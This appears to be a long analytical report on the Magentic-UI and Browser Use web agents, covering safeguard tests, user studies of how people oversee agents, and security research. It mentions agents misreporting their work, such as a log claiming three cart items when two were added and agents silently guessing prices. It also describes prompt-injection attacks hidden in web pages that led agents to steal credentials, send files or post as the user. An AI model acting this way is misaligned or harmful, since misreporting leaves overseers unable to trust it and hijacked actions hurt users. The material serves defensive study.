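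The claim that this help came "at a fraction of the cost" of doing the tasks manually is also unsupported by measurement. The team counted requests for help but did not record the time a person would spend reading plans, approving actions and checking answers. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure productivity, which would require long controlled trials with and without the application.

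### The 24 adversarial scenarios

Magentic-UI has several protections besides the action guard. Its browser and code runner work inside Docker containers, a common type of sandbox. The browser is separate from the user's own and starts without the user's logins, unlike the one in OpenAgents. Users can also list approved websites, and the agents must ask before visiting any other site.

To test these protections, the team wrote 24 scenarios in which someone tries to make the agents do harm. None of the attempts succeeded with the default settings.

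| Type of scenario | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for private data | 4 | In three, the agent asked permission and then could not reach the file. In one, it complied, but the sandbox held no secrets. |
| Deceptive websites and pop-ups | 7 | In six, the agent made a new plan and waited for approval. In one, it left the site. |
| Instructions planted in files | 3 | The agent made a new plan and waited for approval. |
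| Instructions planted in web pages | 9 | In six, the agent made a new plan and waited for approval. In three, it ignored the instructions. |
| An instruction to approve its own actions | 1 | The application blocked access. |

In 18 of the 24 scenarios, the agent stopped to ask the user. The team counted this as a successful defence, which is fair if the user reads the request and understands what is wrong with it, but a tired user might press "accept". Mozannar and colleagues reply that the sandbox and the empty browser would still have protected sensitive material, as they did in the three requests for private files.

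The empty browser gives less protection when people use the application for ordinary errands. To book the shuttle, the employee may have to log in and enter payment details in the agents' browser. Mozannar and colleagues note that if a user is still logged in to Google from an earlier task, the agents might give a malicious site access to the account. In a transparency note, also titled *Magentic-UI* and published with the code, Microsoft advises users to avoid logging in to websites through the agent. Users who follow this advice are safer but cannot use the application for many of the tasks that most need an action guard.

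The test also used only 24 scenarios. Even in a random sample of real attacks, zero successes out of 24 would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 12 percent. But the team chose these scenarios itself, and real attackers can adapt to the defences they meet. Microsoft's transparency note describes the layered protections as effective against these attacks, but also acknowledges that there had been no "systematic effort" to protect systems built on Magentic-UI from prompt injection.

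The team then repeated its tests on a development version, with the protections disabled in the code and the agents running on GPT-4o. Attacks using deceptive websites still failed, but injected instructions led to stolen credentials and other serious breaches.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the protections are necessary, and the contrast between the two versions supports this. But the team switched off several protections together, so the contrast does not show which ones made the difference. The two tests also differed in that the team adapted its attacks to the unprotected version and does not report doing the same for the default one. Other researchers could use the published code to remove one protection at a time and measure its effect.

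### Safeguards that the recipient can remove

The team disabled the protections for this experiment by changing the code, and anyone who downloads Magentic-UI can do the same. Every safeguard described so far runs on the user's computer, so Microsoft cannot enforce it or detect its removal.

In one case the user hardly has to change anything, because the published code already includes an autonomous mode that takes the user out of the team and approves every action automatically. The mode exists for benchmarks, which have no person to approve actions, and Microsoft left it out of the interface. In the transparency note, Microsoft discourages any use except evaluation and warns that the mode lacks the safeguards of the normal version and has not had the same safety testing.

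The guard, the sandbox and the separate browser mainly protect the user, so an employee booking a shuttle has little reason to remove them. A company that builds a product on the code is more likely to weaken the protections, by turning off approvals because customers find them annoying. Those customers would bear the risk of a hijacked agent, perhaps without knowing that the original software included approvals.

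The action guard does little to stop a user with bad intentions, since a fraudster asked to approve the submission of a fraudulent form would accept. Removing the guard would save some clicks and, more importantly, allow many copies of the application to run unattended. The sandbox would protect only the fraudster's own computer. The remaining safeguards are the refusals and monitoring of a hosted model. Microsoft recommends services with these protections, but users can connect a different model in the settings.

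The case against releasing Magentic-UI therefore depends on whether it gave fraudsters something new, which is doubtful. Six months earlier, Microsoft had released Magentic-One, which worked without asking for approval. By the team's own comparison, Browser Use was better at operating websites. Anyone who wanted an unsupervised open-source agent in May 2025 could use either one without having to remove the safeguards from Magentic-UI. Magentic-UI did offer a convenient interface for running several tasks at once, which might save an abuser some work.

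Removable safeguards are also useful for research, since the team's evidence that its protections were necessary came from switching them off. A publisher could try to lock the safeguards, for example by keeping the guard on its own servers, but outsiders could not then repeat the test or try a better design.

### Advice on use under a permissive licence

Microsoft Research gave scientific reasons for the release. In an earlier report, members of the team had listed 12 open questions about communication between people and agents, and they wanted a realistic application for studying them. In the announcement, the team highlighted two: how people can intervene efficiently without constantly watching the agent, and how to protect users from attacks without asking them to verify every action. Mozannar and colleagues invited other researchers to test similar hypotheses and add new mechanisms.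 Microsoft also had a commercial interest, because the application works with the models and agents on its Azure cloud service.

The release has served at least one scientific purpose well by keeping a fixed version available. *MagenticLite*, Microsoft's page for the 2026 successor, which uses small local models, still links to the 2025 code on a separate branch.

In the transparency note, Microsoft describes much narrower uses than the licence allows. It released Magentic-UI for research and intended it for domain experts who can judge the quality and risks of its output. Microsoft says users should always supervise it and review proposed actions "meticulously". It does not recommend Magentic-UI for commercial or real-world applications without further testing and development, or for high-risk decisions in fields such as law enforcement, finance or health care.

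These limits don't fit the application well. Mozannar and colleagues describe it as software for end users, and their examples, such as buying a charger and booking a shuttle, hardly require a domain expert. The application supports multitasking so that people can look away while the agents work. Monitoring progress and carefully reviewing every action requires much more of them than answering whenever a red marker appears, though supervision could mean only the latter.

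The limits are also not binding. Microsoft phrased them as recommendations, and the MIT licence, which the note reproduces, grants permission to use, change, distribute and sell the software "without restriction", provided only that copies keep the copyright and permission notice. A company that sold an unsupervised version to hospitals would be ignoring Microsoft's advice but would not be breaching the licence.

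Advice can still influence people who want to behave responsibly. A university ethics board can require a study to follow the note, and a company's security staff can cite it when refusing to connect the application to customer accounts. A developer who reads that nobody has systematically tested the software against prompt injection knows what work remains. The note may also help Microsoft if something goes wrong, because it would be hard to argue that the company presented a prototype as a finished product.

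The note does almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse, and stricter terms might not do much more, because the prospect of breaching a licence is unlikely to deter someone who plans to commit fraud. Stricter terms would have more effect on legitimate companies, which have lawyers and something to lose. Microsoft chose to let those companies build on the code and relied on them to do the further testing it recommended.

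## User studies run on Magentic-UI, and whether others can repeat them

Microsoft Research published Magentic-UI so that researchers could study how people oversee agents. By December 2026, Microsoft staff, working with an intern from the University of Washington, had reported three user studies based on it. Participants often accepted wrong answers from the agents. A redesigned trace seemed to make them quicker and more confident, but hardly more accurate. Other laboratories could test these findings on new participants, but the published code alone would not let them recreate the conditions of the original studies.

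### One group of participants in two reports

Mozannar and colleagues invited 12 people to hour-long sessions. All had some experience with agents, and half had recently used one that operates a computer. After a demonstration, each participant ran three tasks at once. They had to order a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if it visited four times a year. They commented aloud as they worked, then filled in a usability questionnaire and gave an interview.

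Magentic-UI scored 74.58 out of 100 for usability. Eleven of the 12 participants did not find it unnecessarily complex, but only five agreed that they would like to use it frequently. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people may need little help with web tasks, or that the format may not suit frequent use. Slowness probably contributed too, since eight participants complained about it.

In the interviews, six participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which they considered low-risk, while others wanted approvals for payments, emails and subscriptions. Four wanted to be able to tell the agent what to do instead, not just accept or reject its action. Several would rather have left the agents running in the background, and one said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

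*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports whether participants got the right answers, which the first report left out. It describes a formative study, meaning an early study that guides later design. Like the first report's study, it had 12 participants and used nearly the same three tasks. Several quotations appear in both reports under the same participant numbers, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mention that the study informed several research projects. The two reports almost certainly describe the same people, so they do not count as independent evidence.

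| Task | Correct or acceptable | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza order | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Tuna recipes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 2 | 10 | 1 |

The person and the agents together therefore got the pizza order wrong in one of nine finished attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium passes in ten of 12, for a total of 16 wrong results in 31 finished attempts. The participants rated the application easy to use, so a usability score is evidently a poor measure of how well someone supervises an agent.

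Most of the aquarium errors concerned ticket prices. In six attempts, the agents could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. The agents also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could buy cheaper tickets. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agents were not using the aquarium's official website but trusted the answer anyway.

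The failed pizza order shows that even someone who reads every line of a log can be misled if the agent describes its own actions wrongly. The log recorded three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser had added only two.

The study had no group of agents working without a person, so its results don't measure how much the participants helped. Many errors remained even with a person involved. The participants had used agents before, worked for a large technology firm and knew that researchers were watching them.

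### Shorter traces

Participants had found the trace long and repetitive. For a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of it:

- **Flowchart** drew the agent's main actions as boxes in order.
- **Citation** gave a written answer and a brief account of the process, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification** listed the requirements of the task, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. For a museum membership, one assumption was that the family did not want to bring guests.

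The researchers made these summaries by hand. Designers call this a Wizard of Oz study, in which a person does work that software would do in a finished product. Twelve people took part, eight of whom had been in the formative study. They imagined that they had given the agents a task and returned to find it finished, then decided whether the answer was correct. Each design came with three tasks, two of which the agents had answered wrongly. Participants could always consult the original trace.

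| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 57% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 63% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 77% | 8 min 45 s |

The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages. Specification did best, but only six judgements separate it from Flowchart. Each design was also tested on different tasks, so Specification's may have been easier to check. The scoring differed between designs too. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the team accepted this as correct for both of the wrong Citation answers but for only one of the two wrong answers under each of the other designs.

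The participants' comments are more useful than the ranking. Six justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows a sensible order of steps but hides whether the agent carried out each one properly. A plan to visit a museum's website, find the prices and multiply them is sensible even if the agent reads the wrong price.

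Participants still needed to see the process. They returned to the original trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. One complained that Specification broke up the context. But participants liked its list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. In the aquarium task, such a list could have shown people that the agents had guessed the youth price and treated the family as non-residents.

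### Quicker checks and more confidence

The final study tested an interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the participant to the supporting text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited 12 new participants, again employees of a large technology firm. Each judged eight answers that Magentic-UI had produced with OpenAI's GPT-5, four in a copy of the original interface and four in the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The team varied the order of the interfaces and which tasks went with each, which makes the comparison much fairer than the previous study's. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web freely.

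To compare differences in seconds with differences on a rating scale, the team reported an effect size called Hedges' g. It divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual results:

g = c × (new average − old average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how far individual results typically lie from their average, and c is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the original interface and 230 with the new one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, which becomes −0.65 after the correction. The negative sign means people took less time with the new interface. By the usual convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

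| Outcome | Original | New | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The last column gives the range of true effects compatible with the data. The range for time includes zero, so the saving could be due to chance, although the team presents it as a finding. The range for confidence only just excludes zero, and this was one of several comparisons. The team acknowledges that the study had little statistical power.

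We can also calculate from the published averages that participants in this sample caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface's small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected in the original interface. When participants missed errors, they felt more confident in their judgments with the new interface.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface still showed a tick. An independent checker might do better, but it could also make mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also point out that many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. The study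 did not test whether higher confidence leads people to make worse decisions.

### A similar result from outside Microsoft

Four months later, a team from the University of California, Irvine and Kookmin University in South Korea tested another way to check an agent's work. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes software that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them as live pages. It restores the agent's search terms and filters and highlights the relevant text. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong city, for example, the user can correct the city on the page and keep the other filters.

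Zhang and colleagues first examined 96 recorded runs and found that only about a quarter of the steps were needed to check the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. A language model then selected the pages for HANSEL. About 80 percent of its selections were relevant, and it found 86 percent of the relevant pages.

Fourteen people from a research university tried the software, and only half of them came from computing or engineering. Each checked the agent's answers to eight tasks. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer for each task. They used HANSEL for four tasks and had the agent's answer with links to its sources for the other four. The step-by-step log was available for all eight.

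Participants took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it on tasks they answered correctly, a statistically significant difference. They submitted the correct answer in 82 percent of tasks with HANSEL and 75 percent without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7.

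Zhang and colleagues' result strengthens the evidence that a better display of the agent's work saves time and raises confidence, but it leaves open whether such a display improves accuracy. Based on their published estimate and its standard error, the odds of a correct answer with HANSEL could be anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds without it. Studies with 14 or 12 people are too small to settle the question. The HANSEL team also gave everyone the tasks in the same order, and participants operated the software by remote control, which made some pages too small to read comfortably.

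The HANSEL study used runs of Browser Use rather than Magentic-UI. The team obtained them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that evaluates agents, so every participant could check the same agent behaviour. In Microsoft's formative study, each participant watched a different live run, and some runs went worse than others.

### What other platforms let researchers vary

Several other research systems also support experiments with people and agents. CowPilot, a browser extension, lets a person pause a web agent, act on the page and then resume the agent, so it suits studies of when people step in. Cocoa, which is for scientific research tasks, lets users assign each step of a plan to themselves or the agent, so it suits studies of how to divide up work. According to Mozannar and colleagues, Cocoa's agent cannot hand over control unexpectedly during a task, whereas Magentic-UI's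 can.

Collaborative Gym, which partly inspired the simulated users in Microsoft's tests, lets researchers pair an agent with a simulated or real person. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite its finding that communication errors occurred in 65 percent of cases with real users.

*From SERPs to Agents* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) releases UXLab, the broadest platform for running experiments, as open source. A researcher can connect the same participant page to a search engine, a chatbot or an agent without writing code. The dashboard also controls the questionnaires, the order of conditions and multi-day pauses between sessions. It can export the whole study design as one file for another laboratory to import.

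Zerhoudi and Granitzer set up a demonstration in less than two hours. Eight people planned trips and did similar tasks, using either an agent or a simpler system that ran one search and wrote an answer from the results. They finished sooner with the agent and trusted it more, but felt less in control. The statistics need correction before anyone relies on them. A paired test has one fewer degree of freedom than it has pairs, so eight people should give seven. The paper reports 23, which implies 24 pairs, more than eight people doing two tasks each could have produced.

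Magentic-UI combines editable plans, a shared browser and approvals, so researchers can study how these features affect one another. A narrower platform may be easier to use for studying only one of them. In the final Microsoft study, participants judged saved runs in a copy of the interface, so the study did not need a working agent.

### Who else has used the code

Searches of preprints and the wider web found no user study outside Microsoft that ran on Magentic-UI's code. Unpublished work may exist, and the searches could have missed a study that mentions the software only in its methods.

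The closest example is *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple. The researchers reviewed 11 agents, including Magentic-UI, to map the choices that designers face. They watched demonstration videos and used each available agent for half an hour. They did not build on any of the 11 for their experiments. A researcher played the agent in one experiment, and participants in another tried the team's own prototyping tool, AgentUXlab, which is unrelated to UXLab.

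Star History's *microsoft/magentic-ui* page records about 10,100 stars and 1,000 forks in November 2026, more than twice as many stars as OpenAgents had. These counts show interest in the software but are weak evidence of research use.

The absence of outside studies does not prove that the release failed as research infrastructure. Eighteen months is a short time for a laboratory to learn an unfamiliar system, recruit participants and publish, and Microsoft replaced the main version of the code with MagenticLite during that period. But the three existing studies are weak evidence that the release succeeded, because Microsoft's researchers could have run all of them even if the company had kept the code private. So far, publication has benefited science mainly by letting others inspect the system and check claims about it.

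### Repeating the aquarium task

A laboratory that wanted to repeat the aquarium task in late 2026 and see whether people still missed so many errors could easily get the software. Microsoft still offers the 2025 code, including the interface, the prompts and the logging, and the wording of the task is also public. The laboratory could rebuild the approval screen as it was, which nobody can do for Operator.

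A team repeating the study would have to choose a model, because Mozannar and colleagues used GPT-4o and o4-mini in their evaluations but do not say which one the participants used. Either would soon be hard to get. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), a guide for developers, lists o4-mini among the models OpenAI was withdrawing that year. A thread title in the OpenAI Developer Community gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o. After a shutdown, a model is no longer available through OpenAI's standard API.

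The final study has a similar problem, because OpenAI plans to remove older versions of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Models made for browsing do not last longer. OpenAI planned to shut down one such model, dated 11 March 2025, on 23 July 2026, according to a *Deprecation notice* that a user copied to its forum.

A newer model might find the youth price easily. The failure rate would then fall because the agent had improved, and the laboratory would still not know whether people had become better at supervising it.

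The website is just as hard to hold fixed. The aquarium charged different prices on different days even during the original study. The three participants who noticed wanted to handle this in three ways: using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. A year later, the aquarium may have changed its prices, its membership rules or the page where the youth price appears. The laboratory could calculate a new correct answer, but it could not tell whether the new page was easier or harder for an agent to read.

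Researchers who test agents on live websites regularly find that tasks have gone out of date. Several tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses 15 live websites, referred to dates in 2024 that had passed by the time Mozannar and colleagues ran it. They changed the dates so that the agents could complete the tasks. For example, they changed a search for hotels in Rio de Janeiro from 1 to 7 March 2024 into one for 1 to 5 June 2025, which also changed the season and shortened the stay from six nights to four. The new dates have also passed, so the next team will have to change them again.

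Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also updated the answers to some benchmark questions, and one question needed a note because the film service it mentioned had changed its name. The HANSEL study used almost the same museum question as the final Microsoft study, but specified that the family lived in Washington State. This removed an ambiguity, and so removed an assumption that participants might have needed to notice.

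The laboratory would also need new participants. It could recruit people with similar experience, but probably not employees of the same company. The original sample was so small that even a perfect repetition could give a rather different result. If we treat the attempts as independent, ten failures in 12 are compatible with a true failure rate between about 52 and 98 percent. If the new group failed in seven of 12 attempts, the laboratory could not conclude that anything had changed.

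Finally, the laboratory would have to score the results in the same way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues scored generously, accepting the agent's default assumptions unless a participant had specified otherwise and adjusting the criteria when a participant changed the task. These decisions depend on what each person typed and said. The paper gives the tasks, the counts and selected quotations, but does not mention any release of the participants' logs. A second team therefore cannot rescore the original attempts, as reproduction in the National Academies' sense would require. It can only replicate the study with new people, on a different model and a changed website.

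### Saving more than the code

Developers of coding agents have released more. Researchers at Princeton University published the code for SWE-agent, a program in which a model repairs software, along with records of its runs. Each record contains the model's reasoning, its commands and the computer's output, so an outsider can find where a repair went wrong without running the model again, even if OpenAI withdraws it.

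SWE-agent had two advantages over Magentic-UI. Its tasks use stored copies of software projects, which do not change the way a live website, such as an aquarium's, does. Its benchmark runs also involve no human participants whose privacy its developers had to protect.

Microsoft's researchers could adopt part of this approach now by publishing the agent runs from their final study. Those runs used benchmark questions and began before any participant saw them, so they should contain little or no personal information. With the runs and the handmade annotations, another laboratory could show the same eight answers to a larger group, even after OpenAI withdraws GPT-5, and find out whether the interface leaves accuracy unchanged or whether 12 people were too few to detect an improvement. Publishing the runs is the easiest remedy, and probably the best one for studies in which people check finished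 work.

Recorded runs are less useful for studying what people do while an agent is working. A participant who edits the plan or takes over the browser changes what happens next, and a recording can't show the result. Experiments on approvals could use a recording up to the first approval request, but after a rejection the agent would have to continue without it. Even HANSEL depends partly on live websites, because it replays the agent's actions on current pages. One task asked for the latest posts in an online forum and another for the current American football standings, and both answers change quickly.

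For live experiments, researchers need control of the website. They could build a copy of the aquarium's ticket pages with fixed prices, a working calendar and a box for Washington residents. Every participant would then face the same obstacles and have the same correct answer to find. WebGames, a benchmark Microsoft used to test Magentic-UI, uses a site built for testing agents and displays a password when the agent completes a task. But a copied site takes work to build, and it leaves out the advertisements, delays and sudden changes that made real browsing difficult for OpenAgents. A sensible design would compare interfaces on the fixed copy and then check the main result on the live site.

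Open weights would protect future studies from the withdrawal of models, but they would not recreate the conditions of 2025, because a different model makes different mistakes. Microsoft also optimised the older Magentic-UI for the most capable hosted models, so we might learn little about oversight from a small model's failures. Open weights are therefore more useful for planning a new study than for repeating an old one. UXLab's exported file cannot guarantee an exact repeat either. Zerhoudi and Granitzer claim that it lets another team replicate a study "identically", but their own demonstration relied on a model hosted by OpenAI, which the file cannot contain.

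Participants' records are the hardest to share. The sessions with Magentic-UI included speech, and participants tried a task they chose themselves, which might reveal where they live or what they buy. One participant was uneasy about giving the agent a zip code. Removing names would not be enough to anonymize the records if a screenshot showed an email account.

A team can still share a good deal. Its consent form could ask separately about the agent's trace, the participant's clicks and the audio recording, so that participants can share the first two and withhold the third. The team could publish logs from the assigned tasks only, such as the aquarium passes, and run those tasks in a browser with no personal accounts. It could publish coded results for the rest. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in their appendix, which gives the survey questions, the prompt for selecting pages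 and a count of each type of move participants made between parts of the interface, which other researchers can analyse without seeing anyone's screen.

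## Browser Use and attacks hidden in web pages

The HANSEL study's agent runs came from Browser Use, an open-source library that lets a model operate a web browser. Browser Use is far more popular than OpenAgents or Magentic-UI, so it is a good test of the old argument that many people will inspect open code and get its security flaws fixed. Two teams of security researchers examined it in 2025, and both hijacked it with text on a web page.

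Magnus Müller and Gregor Zunic, who both studied at ETH Zurich, founded the company that maintains the library, according to Y Combinator's *Browser Use* profile. They published the code in late 2024 under the MIT licence, and the company earns money from hosted browsers and agents. On 1 December 2026 the library had about 122,400 stars and 13,700 forks, according to webscraping.app's *Browser Use* page. That is 12 times as many stars as Magentic-UI had. The latest available count of projects that depend on Browser Use is from May 2025, when mykytamudryi's Hacker News post *More than 1,500 AI projects are now vulnerable to a silent exploit* (2025) put the number at more than 1,500.

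### From a web page to a numbered list

Browser Use reads a page's HTML and numbers the elements that a visitor could click or type into. On the shuttle company's page, for example, the date field might be number 12 and the "Confirm booking" button number 41. In the project's instructions from early 2026, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, one command lists these elements and another clicks the one with a given number. The model can therefore choose a button by its number, whereas Operator's model had to work out where the button was on the screen.

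The company changed this design in version 1.0, released on 10 November 2026. According to Browser Use's *browser-use 1.0.8* (2026), the model now writes short Python programs that control the browser. These programs can still click elements by number, but they can also do much more, so a hijacked model has more power.

In both designs, the model also reads whatever strangers have written on the page, so a review, comment or advertisement can contain a prompt injection.

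### Nine harms and what they depended on

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, studied an attacker who can post a comment or place an advertisement on a site the agent visits. The attacker cannot change the agent's code or the user's request, or see the model's reasoning. The user means no harm and leaves the agent to work alone, so the findings apply to unsupervised agents. A watchful user might have stopped some of the attacks.

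The team built a travel website, planted instructions in its comments and images, and gave four agents ordinary tasks such as summarising a page. The agents had different access to the user's data. Do Browser was an extension in the user's browser, with access to every account signed in there. Browser Use opened a fresh browser on the user's computer, without the user's logins but with access to local files. OpenOperator worked in a remote sandbox, without access to the user's logins or local files. OpenAI's Operator was also remote but could keep logins the user had entered.

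Shapira and colleagues identified nine types of harm:

| Harm | What the attack needed | Agents at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on the camera or microphone | Permission already given to a website | Extensions |
| Taking private information | A logged-in session or stored login | Extensions, local browsers, remote browsers with logins |
| Taking passwords or accounts | A password filled in by the browser, or a logged-in session | Extensions, local browsers, remote browsers with logins |
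| Posting, buying or emailing as the user | A logged-in session or stored login | Extensions, local browsers, remote browsers with logins |
| Sending the user's files to the attacker | Access to local files | Extensions, local browsers |
| Ending the task early | Nothing | All |
| Trapping the agent in a loop | Nothing | All |
| Leading the agent to another site | Nothing | All |
| Giving the user false information | Nothing | All |

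Five of the nine harms thus depended on access that a remote browser without logins lacks. The other four can still be serious, since a user given false information may book the wrong flight.

The team measured success rates only on Browser Use, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Attacks that disrupted the task or led the agent to another site succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of trials, and those that stole files or posted on social media in 80 to 100 percent. With so few trials, a measured rate of 80 percent is compatible with a true rate between 56 and 94 percent. The team also reworded some attacks to suit a particular model, so the rates apply to an attacker who has practised. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

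Shapira and colleagues demonstrated individual attacks on the other three agents. Do Browser joined a video call with the camera on, sent a stored Facebook password to the attacker's server and posted a false confession on Twitter. OpenOperator reloaded a page until it crashed. Operator left the travel site for another one, and in a separate test gave the user a summary about the wrong city.

Operator also posted an embarrassing comment from the user's account, but this attack was harder because Operator usually asked for confirmation first. It worked when the user had told Operator to handle the task from start to finish. OpenAI's action guard offered some protection, but an ordinary instruction to work independently weakened it.

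### What the source code revealed

Shapira and colleagues did not need source code to hijack an agent, since the same kind of attack worked on closed products. But open code helped them measure the problem, because they could run Browser Use repeatedly with different models.

Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), from the security company ARIMLABS and three Polish universities, made more use of the code. For *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, they wanted to review a leading browsing agent and chose Browser Use because they could read all of its code. They had to infer the design of closed agents from papers and demonstrations.

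Mudryi and colleagues could see from the code that Browser Use put text from the web page at the end of its prompt. They argue that this made injections more likely to succeed, because earlier research had found that models pay most attention to the beginning and end of a long prompt. They did not test a different order, but anyone with the code could. The prompt also contained no warning about instructions in web pages. An outsider who successfully attacked a closed agent could not tell whether a defence had failed or had never existed.

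Mudryi and colleagues found only one security mechanism in Browser Use, a list of websites the agent was allowed to visit. An error in the code let certain web addresses pass as an approved site while leading somewhere else. A persistent tester might have found this in a closed product by trying unusual addresses, but someone reading the code could also see the cause and how to fix it.

The team also found a weakness in how Browser Use handled passwords. Browser Use gave the model a placeholder, then substituted the real password when the agent typed it. This kept the password from the company running the model, but a hijacked agent could still type it into the attacker's site. Source access made the weakness easier to explain, but Shapira and colleagues' attack on Do Browser shows that such problems can be found without it.

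### How quickly the fixes came

Browser Use fixed the faulty website check in version 0.1.45, released on 3 May 2025, 16 days before the date on the researchers' paper. In *The security debt of browsing AI agents*, a TechRadar opinion piece, consultants from ARIMLABS say the patch came within days of their report and credit open source with speeding up such fixes. Mudryi and colleagues rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), whereas the advisory GitLab published gives it 4.0 (medium). The 9.3 rating seems too high for the flaw alone, since an attacker would usually also need a successful injection to send the agent to the forbidden address.

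Prompt injection itself had no such fix. When Shapira and colleagues reported their attacks, Browser Use replied that protection required several layers, such as lists of approved sites and accounts with limited privileges. This left much of that protection to the developers who use the library.

Other flaws stayed in the public code for longer. The security company Aikido describes three of them in Aikido (2025), *browser-use is vulnerable to Improper Access Control* (2025) and *browser-use is vulnerable to Path Traversal*. The dates in this table come from matching the affected versions to the library's release history.

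| Flaw | First affected release | Fixed release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard browser protections off by default | 6 November 2024 | 17 April 2025 | 5 months |
| Another way around the website restrictions | 23 May 2025 | 20 June 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Unsafe handling of downloads and uploads | 27 August 2025 | 19 May 2026 | Almost 9 months |

More than 77,000 people had starred the project by January 2026, while the file-handling flaw was still there. But people can star a project with one click, without doing the skilled work needed to find such a flaw. The argument that open code is safer because many people can inspect it depends on how many actually read it with security in mind, and nobody has counted them. We also can't compare these delays with those of closed agents, because their makers can fix flaws without telling anyone.

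### From the library to the programs that use it

A fix in the library protects a program only after its developer installs the new version. Nobody appears to have directly measured how long developers using Browser Use took to do this. The Hacker News post called more than 1,500 projects vulnerable 19 days after the fix, but it assumed that none had upgraded and all relied on the website restrictions.

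Some projects may have upgraded late. Many developers rely on software that checks their libraries against a database of known flaws. GitHub's database listed the faulty website check by May 2025, but Python's own database added it only on 29 June 2026, almost 14 months after the fix, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300* (2026). Developers could therefore be warned at different times depending on which database they used.

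Copies of Browser Use's code are another problem, because updating the original does not update them and each maintainer has to add the fix separately. deps.dev's *browser-use/browser-use* page lists four Python packages with other names that give the Browser Use repository as their source. Another package contains part of the library's code, according to Ecosyste.ms' *mcp-browser-use-tools* page.

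Browser Use now tells developers to specify an exact version and upgrade deliberately, because new releases can break existing programs. This also protects them from a faulty or malicious release, but security fixes no longer arrive automatically. The library has had about 140 releases in two years, which is a lot for a small team to keep up with.

Even specialists can miss a public warning. The AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry lists no known vulnerabilities and no outside security testing, although the ARIMLABS paper had been public for months before the Index's cut-off date of 31 December 2025.

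### Attackers can read the code too

An attacker could have found the faulty website check the same way Mudryi and colleagues did, and would have had no reason to report it. The code also shows attackers how a web page reaches the model. Even a fix can help them, because comparing the new version with the old one reveals a flaw that is still present in programs that have not upgraded.

Attackers have also exploited the project's name. In July 2026 someone published a Python package called browser-use-headless, which posed as a browser automation helper and stole credentials from the computers it was installed on, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026).

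Keeping the code secret would remove some of these advantages, but it did not protect Operator from injection. Even without the source code, an attacker can open an account with a commercial agent, watch how it responds to a test page and revise the page until the attack works.

Openness therefore seems to help defenders more with ordinary programming errors than with prompt injection. Browser Use could permanently fix the faulty website check once someone reported it. The tendency to follow a stranger's instructions comes mainly from the model. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model even when the scaffold is public, but they can test defences around it, such as a different prompt or a separate check on each action.

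### How often agents follow injected instructions in 2026

The most informative recent measurement comes from two American universities and Perplexity, which makes its own browsing agent. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a deployed browsing agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They removed private material from the surrounding pages and paired each page with a copy that lacked the injection. Of the 38,675 pairs, 32,187 contain injections found on live sites, and the rest came from an earlier benchmark.

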